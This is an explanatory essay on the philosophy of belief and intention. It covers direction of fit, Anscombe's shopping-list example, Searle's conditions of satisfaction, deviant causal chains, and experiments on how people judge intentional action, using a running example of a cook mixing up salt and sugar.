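# Truth, success and hidden goals: how beliefs and intentions are judged, and what behaviour reveals about them

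## What makes a belief different from an intention?

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for a difference between beliefs, on the one hand, and desires and intentions, on the other. A belief that does not match the world is false, and the person who holds it ought to change it. If a woman intends to post a letter and it is still in her pocket at bedtime, her intention is not false, but she has failed to carry it out, and the remedy is to post the letter.

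The distinction goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when Thomas Aquinas contrasted a mind that has to match the things it knows with the mind of an artist, whose work has to match his idea of it. The modern discussion dates from the 1950s and belongs to the philosophy of mind and language. People also use the distinction every day outside philosophy, for example when they ask whether someone who caused harm meant to do so.

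### What a mental state is about

Most thoughts are about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for a mosquito to go away is about the mosquito. The technical name for this feature is intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses as "aboutness". The name is misleading, because intentionality has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Beliefs, memories and regrets all have it, as do intentions. A vague anxiety that is not about anything in particular lacks it.

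The content of a mental state is what the state is about. The American philosopher John Searle, whose book *Intentionality* (1983) set much of the vocabulary, separates this content from the attitude a person takes to it. He writes the pair as S(p), where S is the kind of state and p is the content. The course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* give the example Bel(Clinton is president). They also give Hate(Harry), which shows that the content is sometimes just a person or thing rather than a whole that-clause.

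In this notation, one content can go with several attitudes. A cook called Mara can believe that the soup is salted, want it to be salted, or intend to salt it. The wording changes for the intention because people normally intend to do things. An intention can be forced into a that-clause, but the result tends to sound off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out, "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that the speaker does not care whether she gets there by her own doing. Still, what Mara believes in the first case is what she sets out to bring about in the last, so the difference between the states must lie in something other than their content.

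### The shopper and the detective

Most later discussions start from an example that the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper buys what he set out to buy and the detective records every purchase correctly, the two lists are the same word for word.

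Anscombe imagines the shopper's wife pointing out that he has bought margarine when his list has butter on it. Changing the word to "margarine" would make the list match the basket, but it would correct nothing, since "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". He has to go back to the shop. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, he should change the word on his list, and it would be absurd for him to swap the packets instead. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), says that the detective amends his list, while the shopper amends the contents of his basket.

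The shopping list stands in the same relation to the basket whether the man wrote it himself to express his intention or his wife wrote it as an order. Another of Anscombe's examples shows that the difference between the two lists is not simply that one comes before the shopping and the other after it. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a prediction or announcing what she means to do, and the words and tense are the same in both cases. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes the two by asking the student for her grounds. A prediction calls for evidence, such as her having failed every other exam in the course, while an intention calls for a reason that makes failing attractive, such as a wish to annoy her parents. If she then passes, she was wrong about the future if she was making a prediction, but failed to carry out her plan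 if she was expressing an intention.

Changing an intention is different from finding an error in it. The shopper may notice that margarine is cheaper and rewrite his list, but then he has replaced one intention with another. A failure in action can also result from a false belief. Anscombe's claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, applies when someone fails to do as she intends and no mistaken belief about the means, or about what was possible, is to blame. Only then is the mistake purely one "of performance". A shopper who picks up margarine because he takes it for butter makes two mistakes. He believes something false about the packet, and as a result his basket does not match his list.

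### Direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, introduced the phrase "direction of fit" a few years before Anscombe's book, for the narrower purpose of distinguishing fitting a name to an item from fitting an item to a name. Anscombe never used the phrase, but Searle and others later applied it to her contrast. In this later sense, a mental state's direction of fit is determined by which side should change when mind and world do not match. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning that the mind has to fit the world, while desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, meaning that the world has to come to fit the mind. The side named first in each label is the one that has to do the fitting. Philosophers still dispute why a mismatch should count against one side and not the other.

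Searle drew much of this from language, where the same split appears. Statements and maps should match the facts, while with orders and promises the facts should come to match the words. His rough test for telling the directions apart is to ask whether it makes sense to call the state true or false. Mara's belief that the soup is salted is either true or false. Her intention to salt it may be sensible or half-hearted, but it is not true or false. The sentence "Mara intends to salt the soup" can be true or false because it is a statement about her intention and, like the detective's list, should match the facts.

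Beliefs, desires and intentions can each match or fail to match the world. Searle uses the term "condition of satisfaction" for what has to be so for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled, or an intention to be carried out. Proust (2012), in *Action*, describes Searle's theory as an attempt to understand intending on the model of believing and desiring. A belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be. Similarly, an intention is carried out if the world changes as its conditions of satisfaction require.

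| State | Mara's case | Condition of satisfaction | Word for success | Direction of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | She believes that the soup is salted | The soup is salted | True | Mind-to-world |
| Desire | She wants the soup to be salted | The soup comes to be salted, through anyone's doing or by chance | Fulfilled | World-to-mind |
| Intention | She intends to salt the soup | She salts the soup | Carried out | World-to-mind |

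Satisfaction in this sense does not depend on feeling pleased. If someone believes that her house has burnt down and it has, her belief meets its condition of satisfaction. A person may also get exactly what she wanted and be disappointed, or never hear that she got it.

### Wanting something and intending to do it

Desire and intention share a direction of fit, so we need something else to tell them apart. The middle column of the table gives one difference. If Mara's brother salts the soup while she is out of the room, her desire is fulfilled, but she has not carried out her intention, because she intended to salt it herself. To desire something is to want it to be so, while an intention is a commitment to do something oneself, and it settles what one will try to do.

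People can therefore want many things that they cannot intend. For example, Mara can want sunshine tomorrow but cannot intend it, though she can intend to hang out the washing if the sun comes out.

Most philosophers accept that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in a thin sense of "want". A man who visits a tiresome uncle out of duty may deny that he wants to go, and he is right that he has no appetite for it. But he is already walking to the station, and trying to do something is the clearest sign of wanting to do it.

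Even a strong desire lacks the commitment that an intention involves. Suppose somebody has just insulted Mara. She badly wants to hit back and, knowing her own record, rather expects that she will. But she may still be deciding whether to do it, and until she decides, she has a desire and a prediction about herself but no intention.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman has done most to explain what the commitment consists of, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, an intention controls what a person does, while a desire is one influence among others. She tends to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and she reasons from it to the steps it requires. If Mara intends to salt the soup and believes that the only salt in the house is on the top shelf, she should either intend to reach the top shelf or drop the plan. Someone who would merely like saltier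 soup doesn't have to do either. Bratman also holds that intentions should be consistent. A person can reasonably want to spend the evening at home and also want to spend it at the theatre, but she is irrational if she intends both while knowing that she cannot do both.

### One action under several descriptions

People speak of intention in three ways. Mara may decide in the morning to salt the soup that evening, which is an intention for the future. In the evening, she takes down a jar with the intention of salting the soup. Then, if all goes well, she salts it intentionally. How the three are related is a large question, but everything that follows depends on one of Anscombe's observations about intentional action.

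An action is intentional only under a description, so the same action can be intentional when described one way and not intentional when described another. In the Greek story, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man on the road. The man is his father, but Oedipus does not know this, so he does not intentionally strike his father, even though he strikes only one blow.

Anscombe finds the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking the agent "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling the house's water supply. Each answer describes the same activity in terms closer to his goal. But if someone asks why he is making a squeaking noise and he replies that he hadn't noticed it, the question does not apply, and he is not making the noise intentionally.

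The last answer in such a chain is close to what people ordinarily mean by a goal, the result an agent's actions are directed at. "Goal" is a looser word than "intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action distinguishes activity that counts as action only in a fairly weak sense from the richer human case, in which a person has commonly adopted a goal after weighing her options and is aware of what she is aiming at. "Goal" can be used in both cases, so one can ask about the goal of a person, an animal or a machine without first deciding how much human-like thought goes on inside.

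An outcome is what in fact happened, whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Mara puts sugar in the soup

Mara keeps two jars that look alike on her kitchen shelf, with sugar in the left one and salt in the right. She adds a spoonful from the left jar to her soup, so the soup now has sugar in it. This could have come about in at least three ways.

In the first case, Mara intends to salt the soup and thinks that the left jar holds the salt, but it holds sugar. She carries out the action as planned, and it misfires because she believed something false, so this is a mistake of belief. In Anscombe's terms, she intentionally tips in a spoonful from the left jar but does not intentionally put sugar in the soup, although these are the same action. If asked why she is sugaring the soup, she will say that she had no idea she was.

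In the second case, Mara knows which jar is which. She intends to take the right one, but somebody speaks to her and she takes the left one. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines such slips as errors in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention. Unlike in the first case, even taking the left jar is unintentional. Mara may well form a false belief afterwards, since she presumably thinks there is salt on the spoon as she tips it in. But that belief results from the slip, because everything she believed about the jars when she reached for the shelf was true.

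In the third, Mara wants the soup sweet. She takes the left jar because she knows it holds sugar, and the soup turns out as she intended. A guest who tastes it and supposes that she mixed up the jars has a false belief about her, so the guest, rather than Mara, should reconsider.

The three cases differ in what Mara needs to fix. In the first, she has to change her mind about the jars as well as fix the soup. If she only fixes the soup, she will probably reach for the left jar again tomorrow. After the slip, she only has to fix the soup, because she has nothing to learn about the jars. In the third case, she has nothing to fix, whatever the guest thinks of the taste.

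Suppose Anscombe's detective has followed Mara home and is watching through the kitchen window, without a copy of the list she is working from. He writes down that she took the left jar and put a spoonful of sugar in the soup. His record is the same in all three cases, and correct in each.

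## Why does a mismatch count against the belief but not against the intention?

The detective at the window cannot tell whether Mara has a false belief about the jars or has made a slip. If her belief is false, Mara should give it up, but she need not give up her intention to salt the soup just because she took the wrong jar. Philosophers broadly agree on both verdicts but have disagreed since the 1970s about how to explain them. The phrase "direction of fit" names the difference without explaining it.

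### What the world ought to do

Searle explains the difference by where the fault lies. If Mara's belief about the jar is false, the belief is at fault, and she can correct the situation just by changing the belief. If she intends to salt the soup but it stays unsalted, she can't correct that by dropping the intention, and Searle writes that the world is "so to speak" at fault.

In *Ways of Meaning* (1979), the philosopher Mark Platts put the same idea in terms of what should change. On this view, falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and people should discard false beliefs. A desire has no failing merely because the world does not match it, and "crudely" the world should change to fit the desire. Sobel and Copp note in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) that Platts set out this view without endorsing it.

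The half about belief sounds natural, but it is harder to see what "ought" could mean when said of the world. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, imagines someone who wants to wear last year's jeans, finds they no longer fit, and exclaims that they ought to. If he is criticising the jeans, he is being petulant. They are not defective, since nobody designed them for his present waist, and they cannot notice that they are too tight and adjust themselves. Frost concludes that such a demand only makes sense when made of something that can recognise it and act on it. Mara's soup cannot do this either.

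If we repair the account by saying that Mara ought to drop her belief about the jar and ought to salt the soup, this "ought" can't be a moral one, because someone who wants to commit murder is not morally required to do it. Nor can it mean that she has a decisive reason to act, unless every desire gives a person a decisive reason to satisfy it, and even philosophers who derive all reasons from desires would want to qualify that. It can't mean that she would be better off, either, since a false belief may do someone a great deal of good and still be mistaken.

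After considering several more candidates, Frost is left with a bare standard of correctness. A belief is correct if it matches its object, and the object of an intention is correct if it matches the intention. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has questioned whether such a standard amounts to an "ought" at all. There is a correct way to play the notes of Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata, but a pianist may have good reason to play them wrongly, such as to make a friend laugh. Frost grants that such standards have only a weak connection to what anyone should do, but still counts them as norms, as a limiting case.

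Sobel and Copp think that normative accounts get the order of explanation wrong. Murder is wrong because of what sets it apart from other killings, and that difference is not itself a moral one. In the same way, they argue, beliefs ought to follow the facts because of something beliefs are or do, and an account of belief should say what that is. It is circular to say that a belief is a state one should hold only if its content is true, while one may properly have an unfulfilled desire. This assumes that beliefs can be true and desires can only be fulfilled, which is the difference that needed explaining.

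In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that belief has any special kind of norm. People do have reasons to adopt some beliefs and avoid others, but he holds that these reasons come from general considerations such as moral or personal value.

### What tends to happen

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) describes what beliefs and desires tend to do, without saying what ought to happen. On his account, a belief that p (for example, that the soup is salted) tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception and to dispose her to bring it about that p.

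This account fits Mara's case. When she licks the spoon and tastes sugar, she stops believing that the left jar holds salt. After her slip, she tastes the soup and finds it sweet, but she still wants it salted and goes back to the shelf. Smith can describe both cases without saying that the soup ought to be any particular way.

The difficulty lies in the phrase "a perception with the content that not-p". If Smith had written that the person perceives that not-p, he would have implied that she already believes it, which would make his explanation of belief circular. But a mere appearance often has no effect on what people believe. Sobel and Copp give the example of an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. So the perception has to be more than an appearance without being a belief.

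Sobel and Copp consider two ways to avoid this problem. One is to require that the person take the perception as evidence that not-p, but to take something as evidence is already to have a belief about it. The other is to replace "perception" with "any state with the content that not-p", but this makes the test too broad. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an intention to visit, so the intention would count as a belief. Similarly, a person who becomes content never to have seen Paris may lose her desire to see it.

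They also give examples of beliefs that survive when they should disappear. Fred is sure that it will not rain, even though he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. It would be odd to conclude that Fred and Jim don't hold these beliefs and only wish that they were true.

Desires can fail the test too. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start to lose, and then she supports another team. She does want the 49ers to win while she supports them, but she loses that desire when she sees that they are losing. In Frost's simpler example, someone who wants a car to be red now, and sees that it isn't, tends to lose that desire because it has become hopeless. She may start wanting the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

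Smith replies that some awkward desires show up in betting, since a person who wants p will be willing to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. But Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and no lottery could award her that. Smith can also point out that he meant his definition to be rough and spoke only of tendencies. This helps with Fred, who may be unusually stubborn, but not with the driver, who is behaving normally.

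His best defence is in a footnote, which says that "direction of fit" is his shorthand for the whole packages of dispositions that make up believing and desiring. Sobel and Copp accept this. They allow that a state may count as a belief because of its role in a person's thinking, including the inferences she draws from it, as long as nobody expects one simple test to identify beliefs. Frost replies that if beliefs and desires are packages of dispositions, there is no reason to expect exactly two kinds of package. A state could disappear when the facts are against it, as a belief does, but move the person to act while it lasts. Philosophers call such hypothetical states "besires".

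Smith's account is about desires, and it fits intentions less well. In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) imagines seeing a woman he takes to be Mary and wanting a kiss from her. When she comes closer, she turns out to be Mary's grandmother. He can still want a kiss from Mary, but if he had intended to kiss Mary on that occasion, he would have to give up the intention. An intention for one occasion therefore ends when the person learns that it has failed, much as a belief ends when the person learns that it is false. If Mara discovers the sugar only after the guests have eaten, she can no longer intend to salt that soup. Her intention has ended, but it was not mistaken, so whether a state survives the discovery of a mismatch cannot determine whether the mismatch counts against it.

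### Intentions about one's own beliefs and desires

Lloyd Humberstone, in a paper of 1992, keeps the "ought" but traces it to the person's own mind. He proposes that part of what makes a state a belief or a desire is a second-order intention, meaning an intention about one's other mental states. He writes the two intentions like this:

- For beliefs: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- For desires and intentions: Intend(p / Wp)

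B stands for believing and W for wanting, intending or having some other favourable attitude. ¬ means "not", and the stroke means "given that". So a believer intends not to believe p, given that p is false. Someone who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it.

This explanation doesn't imply that jars or jeans ought to be any particular way. If Mara wrongly believes that the left jar holds salt, she fails to carry out her own intention to avoid believing falsehoods. When her attempt to salt the soup fails, she also fails to carry out an intention, but that intention was to change the soup rather than her own attitudes, so she has no reason to drop them.

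One problem is that people sometimes disown their desires. A man who is giving up smoking may crave a cigarette without intending to have one. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is too strong a word for such cases, but does not offer a better one.

A more serious problem is circularity. Humberstone tries to explain why failure does not count against states such as intentions by appealing to further intentions. If we ask why failure does not count against a second-order intention, the account can only appeal to a higher-order intention. Humberstone recognised the problem and defended his account against one version. As Frost points out, he could avoid the circularity by replacing "Intend" with "Standard" in both formulas, but then he would again be relying on an unexplained norm.

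In *Changing direction on direction of fit*, Gregory (2012) argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to a standard problem with Smith's, and returns to a normative account.

### What it means for belief to aim at truth

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) explains direction of fit by how a person regards a content. Someone who believes that the soup is salted regards this as true, while someone who wants it salted regards the same thing as something to be made true. Velleman adds that the believer does not make a second judgement, "it is true that the soup is salted". If she did, that judgement would need a further judgement of the same kind, and so on without end.

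But people also regard things as true when they assume or imagine them. Mara may assume, for the sake of planning dinner, that all eight guests will come. If only six do, she is not mistaken in the way she would be if she had believed it. Archer concludes in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that philosophers have confused direction of fit, which belief shares with assuming and fantasising, with an attitude's aim, which determines when one should revise the attitude.

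Archer explains direction of fit by the inferences an attitude can support. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. Nothing follows if the first sentence is replaced with the order "Shut the office door!", and Archer thinks a desire is like the order in this respect. This clearly distinguishes believing from wanting, but we still need the aim of belief to explain what is wrong with a false belief.

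In later work, Velleman says that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. He uses "accepting" for any way of regarding something as true. The aim may be the person's own, as when Mara tastes the contents of a jar to find out what is in it. More often, mental processes that she does not direct keep her beliefs in line with the facts. Shah and Velleman (2005) add in *Doxastic Deliberation* that to think of an attitude as a belief is also to apply the standard that it is correct if and only if it is true.

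*The Aim of Belief*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people can decide to assume or imagine almost anything but apparently cannot decide to believe it. If Mara's belief about the jar was regulated for truth, that regulation failed, and she has a mistake to correct whether or not it spoils the dinner.

Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, objects that the explanation works for guessing but not for believing. Someone who guesses can sensibly be described as aiming at the truth, and this explains why a correct guess is a true one. Owens denies that such an aim explains why a correct belief is a true one, and concludes that believing is not purposive in any interesting sense. The objection is weaker if the "aim" of belief is only what automatic processes do, but then "aim" no longer means what it means for a guesser or a cook.

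An account of what belief aims at does not cover failed attempts. Velleman appeals to causes to account for choices as well. On his view, what a person believes causes the belief, while a choice causes the thing chosen. Frost finds exceptions to this contrast. Someone who believes that her relationship isn't working may help to make that true just by believing it, and tomorrow's events cannot cause a belief that someone holds about them today.

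### Beliefs about the future

Kissine points out that beliefs about the future are also a problem for Searle. Suppose Mara believes it will rain tomorrow, her brother wants it to rain, and the day stays dry. The world has matched neither her belief nor his desire, yet Mara was wrong and her brother was only disappointed. Searle can say that Mara should correct her belief, while her brother has nothing to correct. Kissine accepts this as a description of what reasonable people do once they find out, but thinks it leaves the metaphor of responsibility unexplained.

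Kissine's own solution relies on how each state is connected with its object. Suppose someone sees a man approaching through fog and believes that the man is wearing a red cap. On Kissine's view, the belief succeeds only if the man fits that description and the belief results from the way he is present to the believer's mind, in this case through sight. For an intention, the causation runs the other way. The action must fit the description under which the agent intended it, and it must result from the intention, through her control over her movements. A desire has no causal condition, so Mara's brother gets what he wants if it rains, whatever causes the rain.

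Tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's belief, so something in the present has to connect the two. It can be an event that could cause the future one, or an effect of such an event. Kissine's example is a man who believes that he will get an ice cream. His present intention to get one can lead him to believe it. He could also have the intention without the belief, because he cannot list everything that might stop him. Dark clouds in the west might connect Mara's forecast to the rain in the same way.

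This explains the difference between Mara and her brother without appealing to the weather, since only her state depends on a connection with the facts. The theory is still incomplete, because Kissine works out the causal condition only for beliefs based on sight. For memory and hearsay, he says only that he is confident something similar will work.

### Frost's case against the whole idea

Frost argues that all these attempts fail because there is no single thing for them to explain. If belief and intention really have two directions of the same kind of fit, the accounts of them should differ only in the order of the terms:

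- Ought-to-fit (mind, world)
- Ought-to-fit (world, mind)

If one line needs a qualification that the other doesn't, such as Platts's "crudely", the two lines describe different relations. According to Frost, the second line always needs one. One of the three reasons is the trouble over what "ought" means.

Every belief is either true or false, so the requirement that it be true always applies. Frost contrasts this with Anscombe's example of a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. The man never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect.

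Intentions also differ from beliefs in form, since we don't naturally express them with that-clauses. A theorist can express them that way to match beliefs, but then she has to decide what people can intend. If people can intend only things about their own actions, intentions still differ from beliefs, which can be about anything. If people can intend anything, they can intend that 2 + 2 = 4, and intending is no longer essentially connected with action.

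Frost traces the error to the contrast between mind and world. What is in the jar is separate from what Mara believes about it. But when she takes the wrong jar, what has gone wrong is her own action, not some part of the world outside her. So Frost pairs belief with performance rather than with intention. A belief is correct if it is true, and a performance is correct if the agent does what she had in mind to do. Mara's intention sets the standard that her action fails to meet. Frost reads Anscombe's two lists the same way, though Archer notes that philosophers still debate whether Anscombe held a direction-of-fit theory.

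The view depends on some mistakes being purely mistakes of performance. Humberstone thought every mistake of performance goes back to a false belief. Frost sides with Anscombe and describes a woman who means to press one button on a machine but clumsily stubs her thumb on the side of it. She need not have been wrong about where the button or her thumb was.

Mistakes of performance also differ in timing. A false belief is mistaken for as long as someone holds it, but a person who is still acting may not have failed yet. For example, Anscombe's shopper can put the margarine back before he leaves the shop.

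Frost's account of the failed attempt is the most convincing, because it places the fault in neither the soup nor the intention. Frost's general argument is less decisive. It assumes that a theory of direction of fit must be perfectly symmetrical, and Smith never promised that. Frost sets causal theories aside largely because it is hard to see what a symmetrical one would look like or what use it would be, which is a reason to doubt them but doesn't refute them. Sobel and Copp would also object to Frost's view that norms are part of what makes something a belief, since they think the difference between belief and desire is fundamentally descriptive. The general argument is a stronger objection to philosophers who rely on the symmetry, for example to argue that no state can have both directions of fit and that beliefs alone can therefore never move anyone to act.

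### What everyone accepts, and the other standards for intentions

None of this casts doubt on the two verdicts about Mara. Writers on all sides treat a false belief as mistaken even if it is useful, and none of them thinks an intention is mistaken merely because the person failed to carry it out.

Ordinary English marks the same difference. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, discusses a test from the linguist Friederike Moltmann that uses the word "correct". Calling a belief correct means that it is true, but calling an intention correct, if it means anything, does not mean that anyone carried it out. We can say that Pat correctly believed the meeting would begin soon, but it is odd to say that he correctly intended it to. Grano argues that hope is partly like belief and partly like intention. Someone who hopes for something wants it but must also think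 it possible, which is why "Pat wants to live forever" sounds better than "Pat hopes to live forever".

People criticise intentions on other grounds, such as inconsistency. Bratman requires intentions, but not desires, to be consistent. In an example that Kissine borrows from Searle, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta because she is beautiful and wants not to because she snores. If he intended both to marry her and not to marry her, his intentions would be at fault before he acted on either.

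We also judge an intention by whether the person has good reasons for it. A man who intends to kill somebody out of curiosity, and does so exactly as planned, has made no mistake of performance, but his intention was appalling. Mara had a good reason to salt the soup, and reaching for the wrong jar does not make that reason any worse.

Beliefs have a second standard, since people should also base them on evidence. If somebody swapped the jars overnight, Mara had good reason to think the salt was on the left, and she wasn't careless. She still has to give up the belief once she knows about the swap. After a failed attempt, by contrast, she can try again or decide that the guests would rather have bread and cheese.

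Sometimes a failure does reveal that something was wrong with the plan. The man looking for shark tackle in Oxford should give up his intention when he learns that no shop there sells any. But he would have had the same reason to give it up if he had found this out before leaving the house.

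## When has an intention succeeded?

When the man in Oxford comes home without shark tackle, his intention has plainly failed. Success is harder to judge, because people sometimes get the result they intended in a way they did not plan.

Luck of this kind makes no difference to whether a belief is true. Suppose Mara sees that the kitchen clock reads ten past seven and believes that is the time. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so she is right by luck. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, but her belief is still true. Desires can also be fulfilled by luck.

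An intention needs more to succeed, because it concerns what the agent herself does. Ordinary usage reflects this. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) collected sentences from newspapers and magazines and found that what people intended, planned or decided concerned themselves in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped.

Even a result that comes from the agent's own movements may not carry out her intention. *Can unpredicted outcomes be intended?* (Liao, Li and Deák, 2011) describes someone who searches her desk for a pencil, gives up, and then steps on it as she walks away. She has found the pencil, but she did not intend to find it by stepping on it. The paper concludes that people achieve an intended outcome only if it comes about in the way they expected, a condition young children do not fully grasp.

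### The nephew and the climber

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a harder case in the 1960s. A man intends to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The plan agitates him so much that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

The nephew intended to kill his uncle and did. His intention even caused the death, since he would have driven more slowly if he had not been thinking about the murder. But he killed his uncle by accident. If the police ask why he drove into the pedestrian, he can truthfully answer that he didn't mean to hit anyone.

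Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, described a case in which the problem arises inside the agent's body. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's desire for this result caused the movement that produced it, but he never decided to let go and did not do so intentionally.

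Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. They are a problem for any theory on which an action is intentional simply because the agent's beliefs and desires caused it.

### Searle's causal condition

Searle's solution is to make causation part of what an intention requires. For Mara to carry out her intention to salt the soup, it is not enough that she salts it. She has to salt it because of that very intention. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* gives Searle's conditions of satisfaction for two kinds of intention, using the example of raising an arm:

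- Prior intention: that I raise my arm, and that this prior intention causes me to raise my arm
- Intention in action: that my arm goes up, and that this intention in action causes my arm to go up

A prior intention is a plan the agent forms before acting. The closest ordinary word for an intention in action is "trying". When someone plans to move an arm, the plan normally leads to the trying, and the trying moves the arm.

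On Searle's theory, perceptions and memories have a similar causal condition, but the causation runs from the world to the mind. For example, Mara sees that the cat is on the mat only if the cat's being there causes her visual experience. Beliefs and desires have no such condition, which would explain why luck can make a belief true or fulfil a desire but cannot carry out an intention in the same way.

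The distinction between planning and trying explains what went wrong in both earlier cases. The nephew planned to kill his uncle, but he was not yet trying to kill anyone while he was driving. The climber was not trying to open his hands when they opened.

But an attempt can cause the intended result in the wrong way. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. To exclude such cases, Searle also requires that the result come about more or less according to plan.

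It is difficult to say how closely events must follow the plan. A gunman who aims at the head and hits the heart has surely killed his victim intentionally. If every step had to match the plan, nobody would ever carry out an intention, because nobody plans which nerves will fire. But if only the first and last steps have to match, the man whose shot startled the pigs has succeeded.

It would be too strict to require the causes to take their normal route through the body, because someone with damaged nerves could raise her arm intentionally with the help of an electronic implant. If we instead require a route of the kind involved in intentional action, we are using the notion we wanted to explain. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

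Another objection is that Searle puts too much into the intention itself. A small child can apparently intend to take a biscuit without having any thoughts about causes. We can avoid this objection by treating the causal condition as part of what it means to carry out an intention, so that the child only has to intend to take the biscuit.

### What the agent had in mind

An intention also specifies its result under a particular description. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, and he did. She was his mother, so he married his mother without intending to. In Sophocles' play he had stayed away from Corinth, where he thought his parents lived, to avoid doing that. His wedding therefore carried out one of his intentions and defeated another.

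A report of what someone did stays true if we replace one description of a person with another description of the same person. If Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, then he married his mother. But the same replacement can make a report of what he intended false, because he intended to marry Jocasta without intending to marry his mother. So to tell whether an intention succeeded, we need to know how the agent thought of what she was going to do, as well as what happened.

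If Chisholm's nephew had lost his temper with the pedestrian and run him down on purpose, still without recognising him as his uncle, he would be like Oedipus. There would be nothing deviant about how he killed the man, but he would not have killed his uncle intentionally.

### When people call a result intentional

These examples rely on philosophers' judgements, and philosophers may not use the word "intentionally" as other people do. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe tested ordinary usage in experiments published in 1997, which *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) summarises.

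In the first experiment, people rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, on a scale from 0 to 7. About half first read a definition of "intentional", which had no effect on how much they agreed with one another. On average, each person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. Chandrashekar repeated this experiment in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* with groups of 46 and 817 people and also found high agreement, with or without the definition.

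Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. The students' definitions mentioned wanting a result, thinking about the act and its effects, deciding to do it, and being aware of doing it, but they did not mention skill.

Skill nevertheless affected their judgements about particular cases. In a pilot study, 141 students read about a darts novice who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try, then tries again and misses badly. While 77% agreed that he wanted to hit the triple 20 each time, only 16% said that he hit it intentionally the first time. When he instead hit it again on the second throw, 55% said that the first hit was intentional.

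A further experiment distinguished trying to do something from doing it intentionally. In it, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film. The coin lands on tails. Versions of the story differed in whether David wanted to see the film, whether he knew that tails meant going, and whether he had learnt to make a coin land the way he wanted.

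| What David had | Said he tried to get tails | Said he got tails intentionally |
|---|---|---|
| Desire only | 21% | – |
| Belief only | 31% | – |
| Desire and belief | 81% | – |
| Desire and belief, without skill | – | 3% |
| Desire, belief and skill | – | 76% |

Most people thought that David was trying to get tails if he wanted to see the film and knew what tails meant. But they hardly ever said that he got tails intentionally unless he had the skill to do it. Malle and Knobe concluded that an intention requires a desire and a belief, and that an intentional action also requires skill and awareness.

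This leaves open whether an unskilled David carried out his intention. He flipped the coin as he planned and got the result he was trying for. We could say his intention succeeded by luck, even though he did not get tails intentionally. Somebody who thinks carrying out an intention requires control over the result would say only that he got what he wanted. The students' answers do not settle the question, because nobody asked them whether David had carried out his intention.

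Later experiments suggest that skill matters mainly because it makes success less dependent on luck. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien discusses studies in which a child wants a pink gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. No skill is involved, but people are more likely to say that the child got a pink one intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink. They are also more likely to say so if the child could have used another machine whose gumballs were mostly grey.

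Quillien's explanation is that people judge whether the outcome happened because the agent wanted it. A desire counts as a strong cause if the outcome would not have happened without it and it would still have led to the outcome in slightly different circumstances. The novice's desire to hit the triple 20 fails the second condition, because he could easily have wanted the same thing and missed.

The agent's confidence matters less. In one study, a good bowler called Earl wrongly believes that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. He knocks them down easily, and most people said that he did so intentionally.

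In Quillien's own experiments, judgements about intention followed judgements about causation more closely than they followed the other factors researchers had proposed. But a strong causal link isn't enough to make an action intentional. If Davidson's climber were so nervous that his hands loosened every time he wanted to be rid of the other man, his desire would reliably cause the fall, but he still wouldn't drop the man intentionally. Quillien accepts that the theory needs further limits on the kind of causal link to deal with deviant chains like this one.

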